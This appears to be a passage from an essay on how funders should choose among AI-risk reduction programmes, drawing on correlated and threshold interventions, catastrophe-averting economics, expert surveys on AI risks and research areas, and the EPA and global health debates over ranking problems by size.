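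They conclude that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions from existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, in exactly the same conditions, leaves the risk that both fail at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, cuts that risk to 3%.

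To see how much the weaknesses of real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai rated seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged the standard method of training AI on human ratings of its answers to be vulnerable to five of the seven. They also judged debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to be vulnerable to five, with a sixth unclear. They found representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, vulnerable to two. It could fail if systems learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or if they behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations.

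For a developer that already uses representation engineering, debate is a better addition than human ratings, even though it has at least as many vulnerabilities. This is because Dung and Mai think debate can expose feigned good behaviour, while human ratings share both of representation engineering's weaknesses. However, their vulnerability ratings are exploratory, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Counting vulnerabilities also leaves out how likely each condition is.

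People often advise funders to choose the set of activities with the greatest expected benefit, and also to score each activity and fund from the top of the list until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that these two pieces of advice conflict when the activities' risk reductions are uncertain but correlated. Scoring systems in homeland security, environmental management, computer security and business ignore the correlations, so they generally recommend a worse set than the funder could have chosen.

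In a small example, projects X and Y address the same 0.6 points of misalignment risk, and success in either would remove all of it. Project Z would remove a different 0.2 points if it succeeded. Each project has a 50% chance of success, so the expected reduction in risk is 0.3 points for X or Y alone and 0.1 points for Z. The funder can afford two of the three.

| Pair | If X and Y succeed independently | If X and Y succeed or fail together |
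|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| X and Z | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If X and Y depend on the same untested idea, the funder should replace Y with Z, even though Y scores three times as high as Z.

Correlation would matter less if X and Y addressed separate parts of the risk. Together they would then remove 0.6 points on average, regardless of whether their successes were correlated, and a funder who only wants the lowest probability of catastrophe could ignore the correlation. Cox states the goal in terms of expected utility, which also allows for a decision-maker who would accept a smaller average reduction in risk to reduce the chance of achieving nothing.

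### Averting several catastrophes at once

Programmes can interact through their costs even if they address unrelated dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two catastrophes that will each halve consumption at some future date. People would give up at most 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert one catastrophe. They would give up at most 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because the first sacrifice makes them poorer and the second therefore hurts more. If averting each catastrophe costs 35%, averting either one is worthwhile, but averting both is worse than averting only one.

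In the full model, catastrophes of several kinds strike at random and each permanently cuts consumption by a random fraction. Let wᵢ be the largest fraction of consumption people would give up for ever to avert catastrophe i, and τᵢ the fraction it would actually cost them. Let γ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck assume it is above 1, and convert both fractions into utility:

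Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − γ) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − γ) − 1

Their main theorem is that society should choose the set of catastrophes to avert that maximises

V = (1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

where both the sum and the product run over the catastrophes in the set, and V is 1 if society averts none. Benefits add, but costs multiply. If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, then averting catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. If catastrophe 2 were the only one society might avert, the ratio would only have to exceed 1.

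One of their examples has three catastrophes and γ = 2. Averting the first costs a third of consumption, and people would give up half of their consumption to do it. Averting the second costs 20%, and people would give up 37.5%. The same figures apply to the third.

| Catastrophes averted | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.37 |

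Averting the first catastrophe is the best single project, but the best set doesn't include it. Someone who chose one project at a time would start with it, add one of the others, and stop at V = 1.39, because adding the third would lower V.

Ranking by B/K would give the right answer here, but it fails in another of their cases. In that case, one project has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, for a ratio of 20, and another has a B of 36 and a K of 4, for a ratio of 9. Yet society should carry out only the second, because that gives a V of 7.4, compared with 6.4 for the first alone or for both together.

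These results depend on the projects being large, individually or together, compared with the whole economy. For a $100M grant, K is practically zero, so a funder with a fixed budget only has to maximise the sum of the benefits. The theorem is more relevant to a government considering spending on the scale of Jones's model, where the best level of spending on AI risk alone was 15.8% of GDP. It can also apply to many small projects. If averting each of many small catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them when γ is 2, and 9 when γ is 3.

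Martin and Pindyck also applied their model to seven real dangers, not including AI, using rough estimates. The benefits of averting all seven exceeded the costs, but the best set to avert was smaller. With γ = 2, it excluded climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ = 4, it included climate catastrophe but excluded bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. If γ is exactly 1, these complications disappear and society should avert every catastrophe whose benefit exceeds its cost. The model assumes that people always have some consumption left after a catastrophe, so it can't be used to decide how to weigh a risk of extinction.

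### Programmes that work only above a threshold

So far each programme has had an effect that the funder could estimate. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that the usual way of making such estimates fails for a large class of programmes. It criticises effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do as much good as possible. It says the movement's charity evaluators practise "myopic marginalism": they work out how much good past donations did per dollar, and predict that the next dollar will do about the same. This works for mosquito nets, since one more net does about as much good as the last one.

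It fails when benefits appear only past a threshold. In one of their examples, a farmer needs two people to lift a heavy rock. The first worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who extrapolated from that would never hire a second. Their real-world examples are social customs that each family follows because the others do. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Until shortly before that point, a study of any campaign against it would have found little benefit.

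Many AI policies could have this structure. Suppose there are ten leading developers, and a costly safety standard works only if at least seven adopt it, because with fewer adopters, the other developers take too many of the adopters' customers. If the standard works, it halves the 8 points of risk that racing adds. Four developers have adopted it so far, and the risk has not changed. Someone judging by past results would conclude that spending money on recruiting developers achieves nothing, even though recruiting three more would remove 4 points of risk.

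Suppose our funder can pay for campaigns aimed at individual developers, each costing $20M with an 80% chance of success. One or two campaigns would remove no risk, because they can't reach the threshold. Three have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of reaching it, so they remove 2.05 points on average for $60M. That is 0.34 points per $10M, which is better than A or B. The funder should therefore compare the three campaigns, as one package, with its other options.

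Packages can also do harm if they fail. Côté and Steuwer note that the first people to give up a harmful custom are often worse off. Similarly, a few careful developers might fall behind reckless ones. If a failed campaign added 0.5 points of risk, the package would remove 1.80 points on average instead of 2.05.

Côté and Steuwer would reply that donors rarely know where the threshold is. They accept that Shapley values could in principle handle lumpy benefits, but calculating them requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve. But the funder doesn't need Shapley values, because it only needs the expected effect of the package and doesn't have to divide the credit for the standard among the developers.

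Not knowing the threshold can make the calculation simpler. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number of developers from five to ten. Each new recruit then has a one in six chance of being the one that reaches it, and so removes 4/6 = 0.67 points on average. The actual benefit still arrives all at once, but the expected benefit is proportional to the number of recruits. The funder can therefore use marginal reasoning again, provided it is based on a forecast of where the threshold lies instead of on past results.

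The funder may instead know the threshold but be unsure what others will do. For example, a treaty usually states how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. Suppose the standard's threshold is seven developers, none has adopted it yet, and the funder can certainly get one developer to adopt it. That developer makes the difference only if exactly six of the other nine adopt the standard.

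| Chance that each of the other nine adopts it | Chance that exactly six do | Expected effect of the extra developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 16% | 0.66 points |
| 70% | 27% | 1.07 points |
| 90% | 4% | 0.18 points |

The same recruit is worth about 13 times as much in the third row as in the first. A contribution to a threshold programme is worth most when the result is in doubt, and little when the programme is almost certain to fail or succeed without it. The table treats the developers' decisions as independent, but they probably aren't, because developers watch each other. If they tend to join or refuse together, a close result is less likely in the third row. But one developer's decision may also persuade others, and the funder should count that too.

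These forecasts are much less reliable than the results of a mosquito-net trial, so a funder might prefer programmes with better evidence. Côté and Steuwer answer that if a test can't detect lumpy benefits, its failure to find them is no reason to think a programme lacks them. They conclude that donors may support either kind of programme, since neither side's reasons are decisive. That seems too permissive here, because a funder who can't say whether a campaign's chance of success is 40% or 60% may still be confident that it is high enough to beat the alternatives. Côté and Steuwer concede that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

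### A procedure for a short list

With ten or so candidates, a funder could work through the following steps in a spreadsheet.

1. List things the funder can actually buy. Programmes that achieve little without each other go on the list as a package, and a programme that could be larger or smaller appears at two or three sizes.
2. Write out the combinations and remove those that cost much more than the budget. Ten programmes have 1,024 combinations, including buying nothing, but the budget will usually rule out most of them.
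3. Estimate how far total risk would fall if the funder bought the whole combination. Start with the sum of the separate effects. Then correct it wherever two programmes block the same route, leave another route open, or depend on the same untested idea.
4. Take the best two or three combinations and find out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change their order. Spend any remaining research time on that estimate.

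Suppose our funder adds the package of three campaigns to its list. Four developers have already signed up, the threshold is known to be seven, and failure does no harm. If the standard and the testing agreement each remove their percentage of the racing risk the other leaves, the best combination within $100M is now A, C and the package. It costs $90M and removes 2.88 points on average, compared with 2.32 for B and C. The funder could also find this combination by ranking interventions by points per dollar, provided the three campaigns are listed as one item.

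The choice depends on the 51% chance that the campaigns reach the threshold, which assumes an 80% chance for each of the three developers. B and C would be better if the overall chance were below 35%, or about 71% for each developer. The funder should therefore talk to the three developers before committing the $60M.

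## Compare the rankings with expert judgement on AI

The effects in the funder's spreadsheet are guesses. Experts have also made guesses about many of the same problems, and surveys of them can show whether the funder's figures are out of line. But most of these surveys are about how dangerous each risk is, and only a few are about what would reduce it.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three.

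Each expert rated only risks within their own field. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address its risks.

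The 18 risks that the experts put at 10% or more under business as usual overlap, so the percentages are estimates of severity and not shares of catastrophe risk. If a developer racing its competitors released a system that helped someone build a biological weapon, the deaths could count under "competitive dynamics", "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The press release for the study, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the percentages into one overall figure.

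"Catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes here, including more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state, and irreversible authoritarian rule. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to judge each risk by the worst type of harm it could cause. A funder who mainly wants to prevent deaths therefore can't tell how much of the figure for power centralisation involves deaths. The thresholds for deaths and money don't match either. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

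### How far each risk fell

The experts expected mitigations to reduce every risk. The table shows seven of them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
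| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

The 17% for environmental harm and the final 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. They are less certain than the other figures because the same article misreports the experts' most common concern as fraud, when the study found it was weapons and cyberattacks.

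Power centralisation starts above competitive dynamics, but mitigations lower it by 7 points, compared with 10 for competitive dynamics. It therefore ranks higher by danger but lower by how much mitigations help. Environmental harm also starts slightly above competitive dynamics and falls only half as far.

Ranking the risks by percentage fall changes the order again. Dangerous capabilities has one of the two largest falls in points, but its percentage fall is about level with that of false information, which starts much lower. Competitive dynamics has the largest percentage fall and environmental harm the smallest, regardless of rounding. The four risks with falls between 43% and 47% are too close to rank.

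The MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive chart, *Severity Rankings*, shows all 24 risks under both scenarios. The four largest falls in percentage points were for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment. Five risks stayed above 10% after mitigations: four of those in the table, plus inequality and unemployment (11%). The other 19 ended between 5% and 10%. Six of those 19 had started below 10%, so none of the six can have fallen by half or more.

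The researchers also calculated the average severity of each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Mitigations lowered this average by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. A funder who looked only at average severity would see little reason to prefer one risk to another.

The reversal between power centralisation and competitive dynamics may be partly due to chance. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so the data hardly show which is higher. The groups of raters also differed, with 80 experts rating power centralisation, 68 rating competitive dynamics and only 34 rating environmental harm.

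Averages can also hide disagreement, and the researchers found that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. If nine of ten experts put a risk at 2% and the tenth put it at 50%, the average would be about 7%, which hardly any of them would endorse.

The whole panel may also be too pessimistic. Its members specialise in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. The Delphi study notes that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. If every probability were ten times too high, the falls in percentage points would be a tenth as large, but the falls relative to the starting risk would stay the same.

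### Why a large fall may not mean a tractable risk

The percentage falls may not measure tractability. The researchers offer three explanations for why the higher risks fell by more points: mitigations may work better against them, people may already be working on them, or higher numbers may have more room to fall. They say their design can't distinguish between these.

The percentages help a little in assessing the last explanation. If every risk fell in proportion to its size, the last column would be the same in every row, but it ranges from 29% to 58%. The difference between the other two explanations matters for the next grant, because a tractable risk is a good place for more money, while a risk that others are already reducing may not need it.

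The experts also had to decide for themselves what the mitigations were, and the researchers accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose meaning was unclear even to specialists. Nobody estimated what the policies would cost, so the 8-point fall for misalignment might cost ten times as much as the 6-point fall for false information, or a tenth as much.

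The scenario may overstate the benefit of working on competitive dynamics in particular. A developer that slows down bears the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit, which is much of why racing is hard to stop. But "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that organisations and governments make an effort. The 58% may therefore apply only once rivals cooperate, whereas a funder pays for an attempt to get them to cooperate. A campaign that raised the chance of the mitigations for competitive dynamics by 5 percentage points would lower the risk by 0.05 × 9.6, or about 0.5 percentage points. A campaign on power centralisation would have to raise the chance of mitigations there by 7 percentage points to do as well.

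The experts' written comments don't settle how tractable the risks are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary, presents five comments as views on "tractability". In one, an expert calls power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", which fits the fairly small fall in its rating. On misalignment, however, the comments and ratings seem inconsistent. An AI-written summary of comments, shown to experts during the study, described most of those who discussed pragmatic mitigations for misalignment as sceptical. One expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Yet the average rating fell by nearly half. Perhaps the sceptics were more likely to write comments.

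The Delphi study says that it did not measure tractability, and that decision-makers may want to focus on risks that are both severe and possible to reduce. But its introduction cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. According to MIT Sloan, the team will next examine whether AI developers and large companies are responding in proportion to the experts' concern. A company's response could be disproportionately small because it is neglecting a serious risk, or because it has found that its money does more good elsewhere.

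### Research areas rated at $10M

A survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did ask about tractability. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from a list of 105. Respondents gave each area two scores from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
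- Tractability: an extra $10M over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, at 20.22. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms.

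This is closer to the three-factor formula than a ranking of dangers is, but the scores don't measure amounts of risk. Two areas can both get a 5 for importance even if solving one would prevent ten times as much harm as solving the other. The second statement is about research progress, but $10M could produce an excellent test that no developer uses. The word "measurable" may also favour evaluations, because progress on a test is easier to measure than progress in understanding how a model reasons.

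O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that respondents rated as important but much less tractable at this scale. The number in brackets is how many respondents rated each area.

| Research area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Controlling who can reach a model, and how | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | Keeping tampered components and code out of AI systems | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
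| Mechanistic understanding and limits of reasoning | Finding out how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Weight security and key management | Protecting a model's weights from theft | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | Shielding models and data while computers process them | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
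| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Spotting tampering with a model or its training data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

Only two areas scored below 3, which is neutral, so "not tractable" would be too strong a description of most of these. Research on how language models reason is even among the 15 most promising areas, because its importance score is so high.

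Most of the list is security work, which O'Brien and colleagues think needs larger programmes lasting several years. A funder with the survey's $10M might reasonably not fund it, but the low scores are weak evidence of what $100M would achieve. Funders now make grants far larger than $10M. For example, Coefficient Giving approved $160M for one alignment organisation in 2026.

The ranking rests on very few answers. The top area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If one of those four people had rated its tractability one point lower, it would have dropped to third. The same change by one of the second area's three raters would have moved it to fifth. No area had more than 16 raters, and 29 of the 105 areas had too few to be ranked.

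Many respondents may also have been judging whether their own field deserves another $10M, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew. That is a sensible way to find expertise, but because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much rating their own fields affected the scores. The answers also date from late December 2024 to early March 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues note that new problems have appeared since, including some related to reasoning models.

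The survey is still useful for making a shortlist. Respondents agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and disagreed most about ways of implementing safety mechanisms, including hardware and infrastructure security. Where specialists disagree, a funder could learn more by asking two of them for their reasons than by averaging their scores.

### Measures rated by agreement

An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures that AI companies could take, instead of about risks or research areas. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

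Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information got the most agreement, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Risk assessments before a model's release got 70% to 86%, and independent audits before release got 62% to 87%. For each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of experts thought it was technically feasible, so feasibility barely helps narrow the list.

The 91% is a proportion of experts, and the risk might fall by much less. Suppose all experts agree that one measure would cut a risk by 5%, while 60% of them think a second measure would halve the risk and the rest think it would do nothing. The second measure has an average expected effect of 30%, six times that of the first, but gets only 60% agreement. Surveys like this tend to favour measures that nobody objects to over those that might achieve a lot.

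Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators oversaw it. For the identity law, the funder had to estimate much of this, including whether the government would pass it. The assumptions make sense for a regulator choosing what to require, but a funder paying for a campaign would need to account for its chance of success and for poor enforcement.

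The experts also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures, and the three measures above each appeared in more than 40% of these combinations. Choosing combinations is a step towards judging measures as a set, but counting how often each measure appears doesn't show which ones work well together, because two popular measures might catch the same failures.

The later biosecurity forecasts suit this purpose better because experts estimated the risk with and without named safeguards. The Delphi researchers suggest a separate study of how effective and tractable different mitigations are. That study would help a funder most if it specified each measure, who would carry it out, by when and at what cost, and if the same experts gave a probability with and without the measure.

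Even a well-designed survey would only measure beliefs. Experts can say from experience whether a company can run an audit, but nobody has seen an audit prevent an AI catastrophe. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as many were about how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Only trials and records of past incidents can show whether a measure works, and they usually cover only one step on the way to a catastrophe.

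### Checking the funder's estimates

Readers can still use the Delphi figures to spot an implausible estimate. In the funder's model, the identity law would remove about half of the misuse risk if it passed. The experts expected all pragmatic efforts together to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by only 43%. One law seems unlikely to reduce risk more than a set of measures that probably includes similar ones.

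The experts' category also covers governments building autonomous weapons, which an identity law would hardly affect, and the experts may have imagined modest policies. But the funder should still be able to explain why its estimate is so high. The estimates for A and C don't raise the same concern, because A removes 3% of the misalignment risk and C removes 10% of what racing adds, while the experts expected all efforts together to remove 47% and 58%, respectively.

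Suppose the funder decides that the law would achieve half of the 43%. Its campaign raises the chance of the law passing by 80 percentage points, so B now removes 0.8 × 0.21 × 4, or about 0.7 points, instead of 1.6. C removes more than that for a quarter of the price.

The funder had planned to buy A, C and the package of three campaigns. With the lower estimate for B, it can be less sure that the package will work and still prefer that plan. Previously, B and C would have been the better choice if the campaigns had less than a 35% chance of reaching the threshold. Now B and C are better only if that chance is below about 11%, which corresponds to a 47% chance of persuading each developer.

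## What happened when health and environmental agencies ranked problems by size

The experts in the Delphi study rated how dangerous AI risks are, but not how easily anyone could reduce them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same in 1986, when it began comparing the problems it might work on. Officials, scientists and campaigners then argued for years about whether such a ranking should direct the agency's money. Health economists had a similar argument about ranking diseases, though they had much better evidence about what treatments achieve.

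### Thirty-one environmental problems

About 75 of the EPA's managers and experts compared environmental problems for *Unfinished Business*, which the agency published in 1987. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern 1987) describes their method. They divided the problems into 31 areas, such as indoor radon, pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. They then ranked the areas separately by cancer risk, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and harm to "welfare", which includes poor visibility and damaged materials. No problem ranked high on all four lists, and the staff did not try to combine the lists.

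The rankings were a poor match for what the agency was doing. Its effort followed public opinion more closely.

| Problem | Risk, as EPA staff ranked it | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

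The staff left out how controllable each risk was. According to Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, they did this to keep the project manageable and to make it less threatening to participants, because the results would not translate directly into recommendations about whose programme should grow.

Morgenstern admits that without this information nobody could be certain that moving money towards the high-ranking problems would help, but strongly suspects it would. Morgenstern argues that returns diminish within each problem area and the first steps against any large, neglected problem are very cost-effective. Even where the agency could not regulate, it could pay for research, educate the public or help to draft a law.

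This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on everyone neglecting the problem, and the study compared risks only with the EPA's own effort. Consumer products, for example, ranked high for health risks and got little attention from the EPA, but they were mainly the responsibility of the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

The staff also ranked the risk that remained with existing controls in place. Water pollution from factories and cities, for example, posed less risk partly because the agency had spent so much on controlling it, so a low ranking did not show that the agency could safely cut a programme. Morgenstern says the results bear directly only on where to add effort, although any reallocation also has to take money from somewhere.

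### From large problems to large opportunities

In 1989 the EPA's new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the study. Their report, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised the staff for attempting the comparison but criticised the 31 categories. Because the categories followed the agency's laws and departments, the staff had compared mixtures of pollutants with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and with groups of people, such as workers. They had also left out the loss of habitats and of genetic diversity, although the board's experts put habitat destruction and species loss among the four most serious ecological problems.

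The board's first recommendation was that the EPA should direct its efforts according to "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". The agency would compare risks, look for cost-effective ways to reduce them, and choose the best. One subcommittee listed 60 possible measures for 13 problems. It proposed judging each measure by how much risk it would remove, how likely it was to succeed, what it would cost, how quickly the agency could carry it out, and whether it would merely move pollution elsewhere, such as from air to water. A funder estimating the effect of the identity law needs to consider much the same factors, including whether the law would displace harm rather than reduce it.

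But the board did not apply this principle consistently. Its budget recommendation advised the EPA to move money "toward those problems posing the greatest risks", though it added that spending need not be exactly proportional to risk, since some risks are cheap to reduce. An official could therefore cite the report to defend funding either the largest problem or the one that offered the best opportunity to reduce risk.

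In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt gives an example in which a little extra money does the most good when spent on the smallest of three risks. Hammitt says that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for allocating resources.

Splitting air pollution into ozone, particles and so on can also change a ranking of risks, just as splitting misalignment into scenarios does in surveys about AI. Hammitt points out that ranking interventions instead of risks avoids much of this problem, because an analyst can assess each intervention separately and group those with similar cost-effectiveness. But it requires far more information, including what each intervention costs, how well it works and what new risks it creates.

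Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the ranking is for. Many American states and cities made their own comparisons after the EPA did, often with public participation. Hammitt thinks many of them cared more about building agreement or educating people than about dividing a budget, and for those purposes ranking the risks themselves can be useful. People can also agree on a measure without agreeing on which risk is worse, because they may support it for different reasons.

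### The "worst things first" debate

Reilly released the board's report with a speech, *Aiming Before We Shoot* (1990), that called for a national debate on environmental priorities. In November 1992, supporters and opponents of ranking by risk met at a conference in Annapolis, Maryland. *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects the conference papers. One part covers the EPA's approach, and another covers three alternatives, based on pollution prevention, environmental justice and technological innovation.

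The best argument for ranking is that an agency with a limited budget always sets priorities, even if it doesn't admit it. If it doesn't compare problems openly, its priorities will follow old laws and public alarm. The Science Advisory Board warned that spending money on smaller risks at the expense of larger ones leaves people facing "needlessly high risks". A public ranking at least lets critics see the assumptions and dispute them.

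Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, raised another objection, that risk assessments depend so much on judgement that a clever analyst can get any result by choosing the assumptions. This is a serious worry, but it applies at least as much to estimates of what a measure would achieve, because those need more assumptions.

The case for prevention seems stronger. Someone who ranks existing harms may never ask whether people could do without the activities that cause them. Suppose factories use a solvent that slightly raises their workers' cancer risk, pollutes a little groundwater and adds a little to smog. On a list like the EPA's, the solvent is a small part of three different problems, so it may never get much attention. If a harmless substitute costs about the same, getting factories to switch could still be one of the best things the agency can do.

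But this is an objection to ranking problems by size, and a ranking of measures would put the substitute near the top. Supporters of prevention and an economist like Hammitt therefore agree on this point more than the debate suggested. They disagree if every activity that damages the environment should be a priority for prevention, as the biologist and campaigner Mary O'Brien essentially proposed. Even then, an agency would have to decide which activity to address first.

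The objection from environmental justice would still apply if agencies ranked measures instead of problems. A hazard that adds little to the national total may fall almost entirely on one poor neighbourhood, and the measure that removes the most risk per dollar may do nothing for the people who live there. The choice depends on how much weight to give fairness, which estimates of risk cannot determine.

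Ranking by risk soon lost support within the EPA. Esty recounts in *What's the Risk in Risk?* that Carol Browner, who led the agency under President Clinton, removed risk from its list of guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental group leaders. Many environmentalists thought that risk analysis slowed regulation. Even before this, a dozen or so separate laws had left the agency little room to set priorities across different problems, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

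The Science Advisory Board later began updating its 1990 report. The board planned to list risks together with cost-effective options for reducing them, according to *The role of risk in environmental decision making*, which describes part of the project.

### Whether planners need to know the total burden of a disease

The Global Burden of Disease study adds up the years of healthy life that people lose to each disease and injury, through early death or ill health. Each lost year counts as one disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. The first version, led by Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, supported the World Bank's 1993 recommendations on which cost-effective treatments countries should provide.

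Williams (1999), in *Calculating the global burden of disease*, argued on economic grounds that planners don't need the total years lost to each disease to set priorities, and that these totals can mislead. A health planner with an extra $1M can help only some patients. To spend it well, the planner has to know how many healthy years each available treatment would gain for that $1M. Once the planner knows this, the totals make no difference to the choice.

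Suppose a country loses 1,000,000 healthy years annually to disease X and 50,000 to disease Y. Treating X gains a healthy year for every $500, while treating Y gains one for every $50. A planner with an extra $1M would gain 2,000 healthy years by spending it on X and 20,000 by spending it on Y. Y would still be the better choice if X were ten times as common. The totals would mislead a planner who chose X because it is 20 times as large a problem. Producing them also costs money that could have paid for trials of treatments.

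Murray and Lopez (2000), in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach*, replied to Williams. One can defend burden totals without claiming that they should determine spending, partly because a cost per healthy year applies only while there are patients left to treat. If the planner had $10M, treating Y at $50 per healthy year would appear to gain 200,000 healthy years, four times as many as Y takes. If the treatment can really gain only 30,000, for $1.5M, the planner should spend the other $8.5M on X, which gains another 17,000 at $500 each.

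Another argument for ranking diseases by size is that a list of treatments leaves out diseases that have no good treatment. A planner who looks only at the list may not notice that one of these diseases causes the greatest loss of healthy years. A large loss is a reason to ask whether research could find a treatment.

Planners also need figures they can compare. Information on the causes of ill health often comes from incomplete and scattered sources, and groups campaigning on one disease have no reason to check their figures against those of other groups. Lopez later wrote in *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework* that reliable, comparable information on the causes of disease is "a critical input for debates about priorities".

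Williams's side has the better argument about the extra $1M. With $10M the planner does need a measure of size, but the relevant one is the 30,000 years the treatment could gain, not the 50,000 lost to Y, much as avoidable burden matters more than attributable burden. Estimating the 30,000 usually requires the same data on who is ill that the burden study collects. The argument about research is weaker, because a disease can be common even when scientists have no promising leads on it.

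Analysts who help governments decide which treatments to pay for now often combine cost-effectiveness with scale. They estimate how many healthy years a treatment would gain and subtract the number that the same money would have gained elsewhere in the health system:

net gain = healthy years gained − cost / k

where k is what the health system currently pays to gain one healthy year. Let k be $1,000. Treating Y gains 30,000 healthy years for $1.5M, and that money would otherwise have gained 1,500, so the net gain is 28,500. Suppose that $100M could be spent on treating X before the patients ran out. It would gain 200,000 healthy years, against 100,000 elsewhere, for a net gain of 100,000.

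The planner should therefore fund Y first, since it does more good per dollar, but treating X would do more good in total. A health minister with time to push through only one new programme might reasonably choose X. The size of X matters here because the treatment works and costs less than the alternatives. If treating X cost $2,000 per healthy year, expanding the treatment would increase the net loss.

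### Life-saving programmes in the United States

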